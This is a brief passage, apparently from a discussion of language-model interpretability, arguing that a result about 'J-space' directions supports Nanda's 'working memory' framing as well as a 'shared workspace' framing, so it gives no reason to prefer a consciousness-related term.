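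The idea of a shared workspace predicted this result, while a plain description of J-space directions as ones that make certain words more likely later would not have. But Nanda's "working memory" predicts it equally well, so the result is no reason to prefer a term that refers to consciousness.
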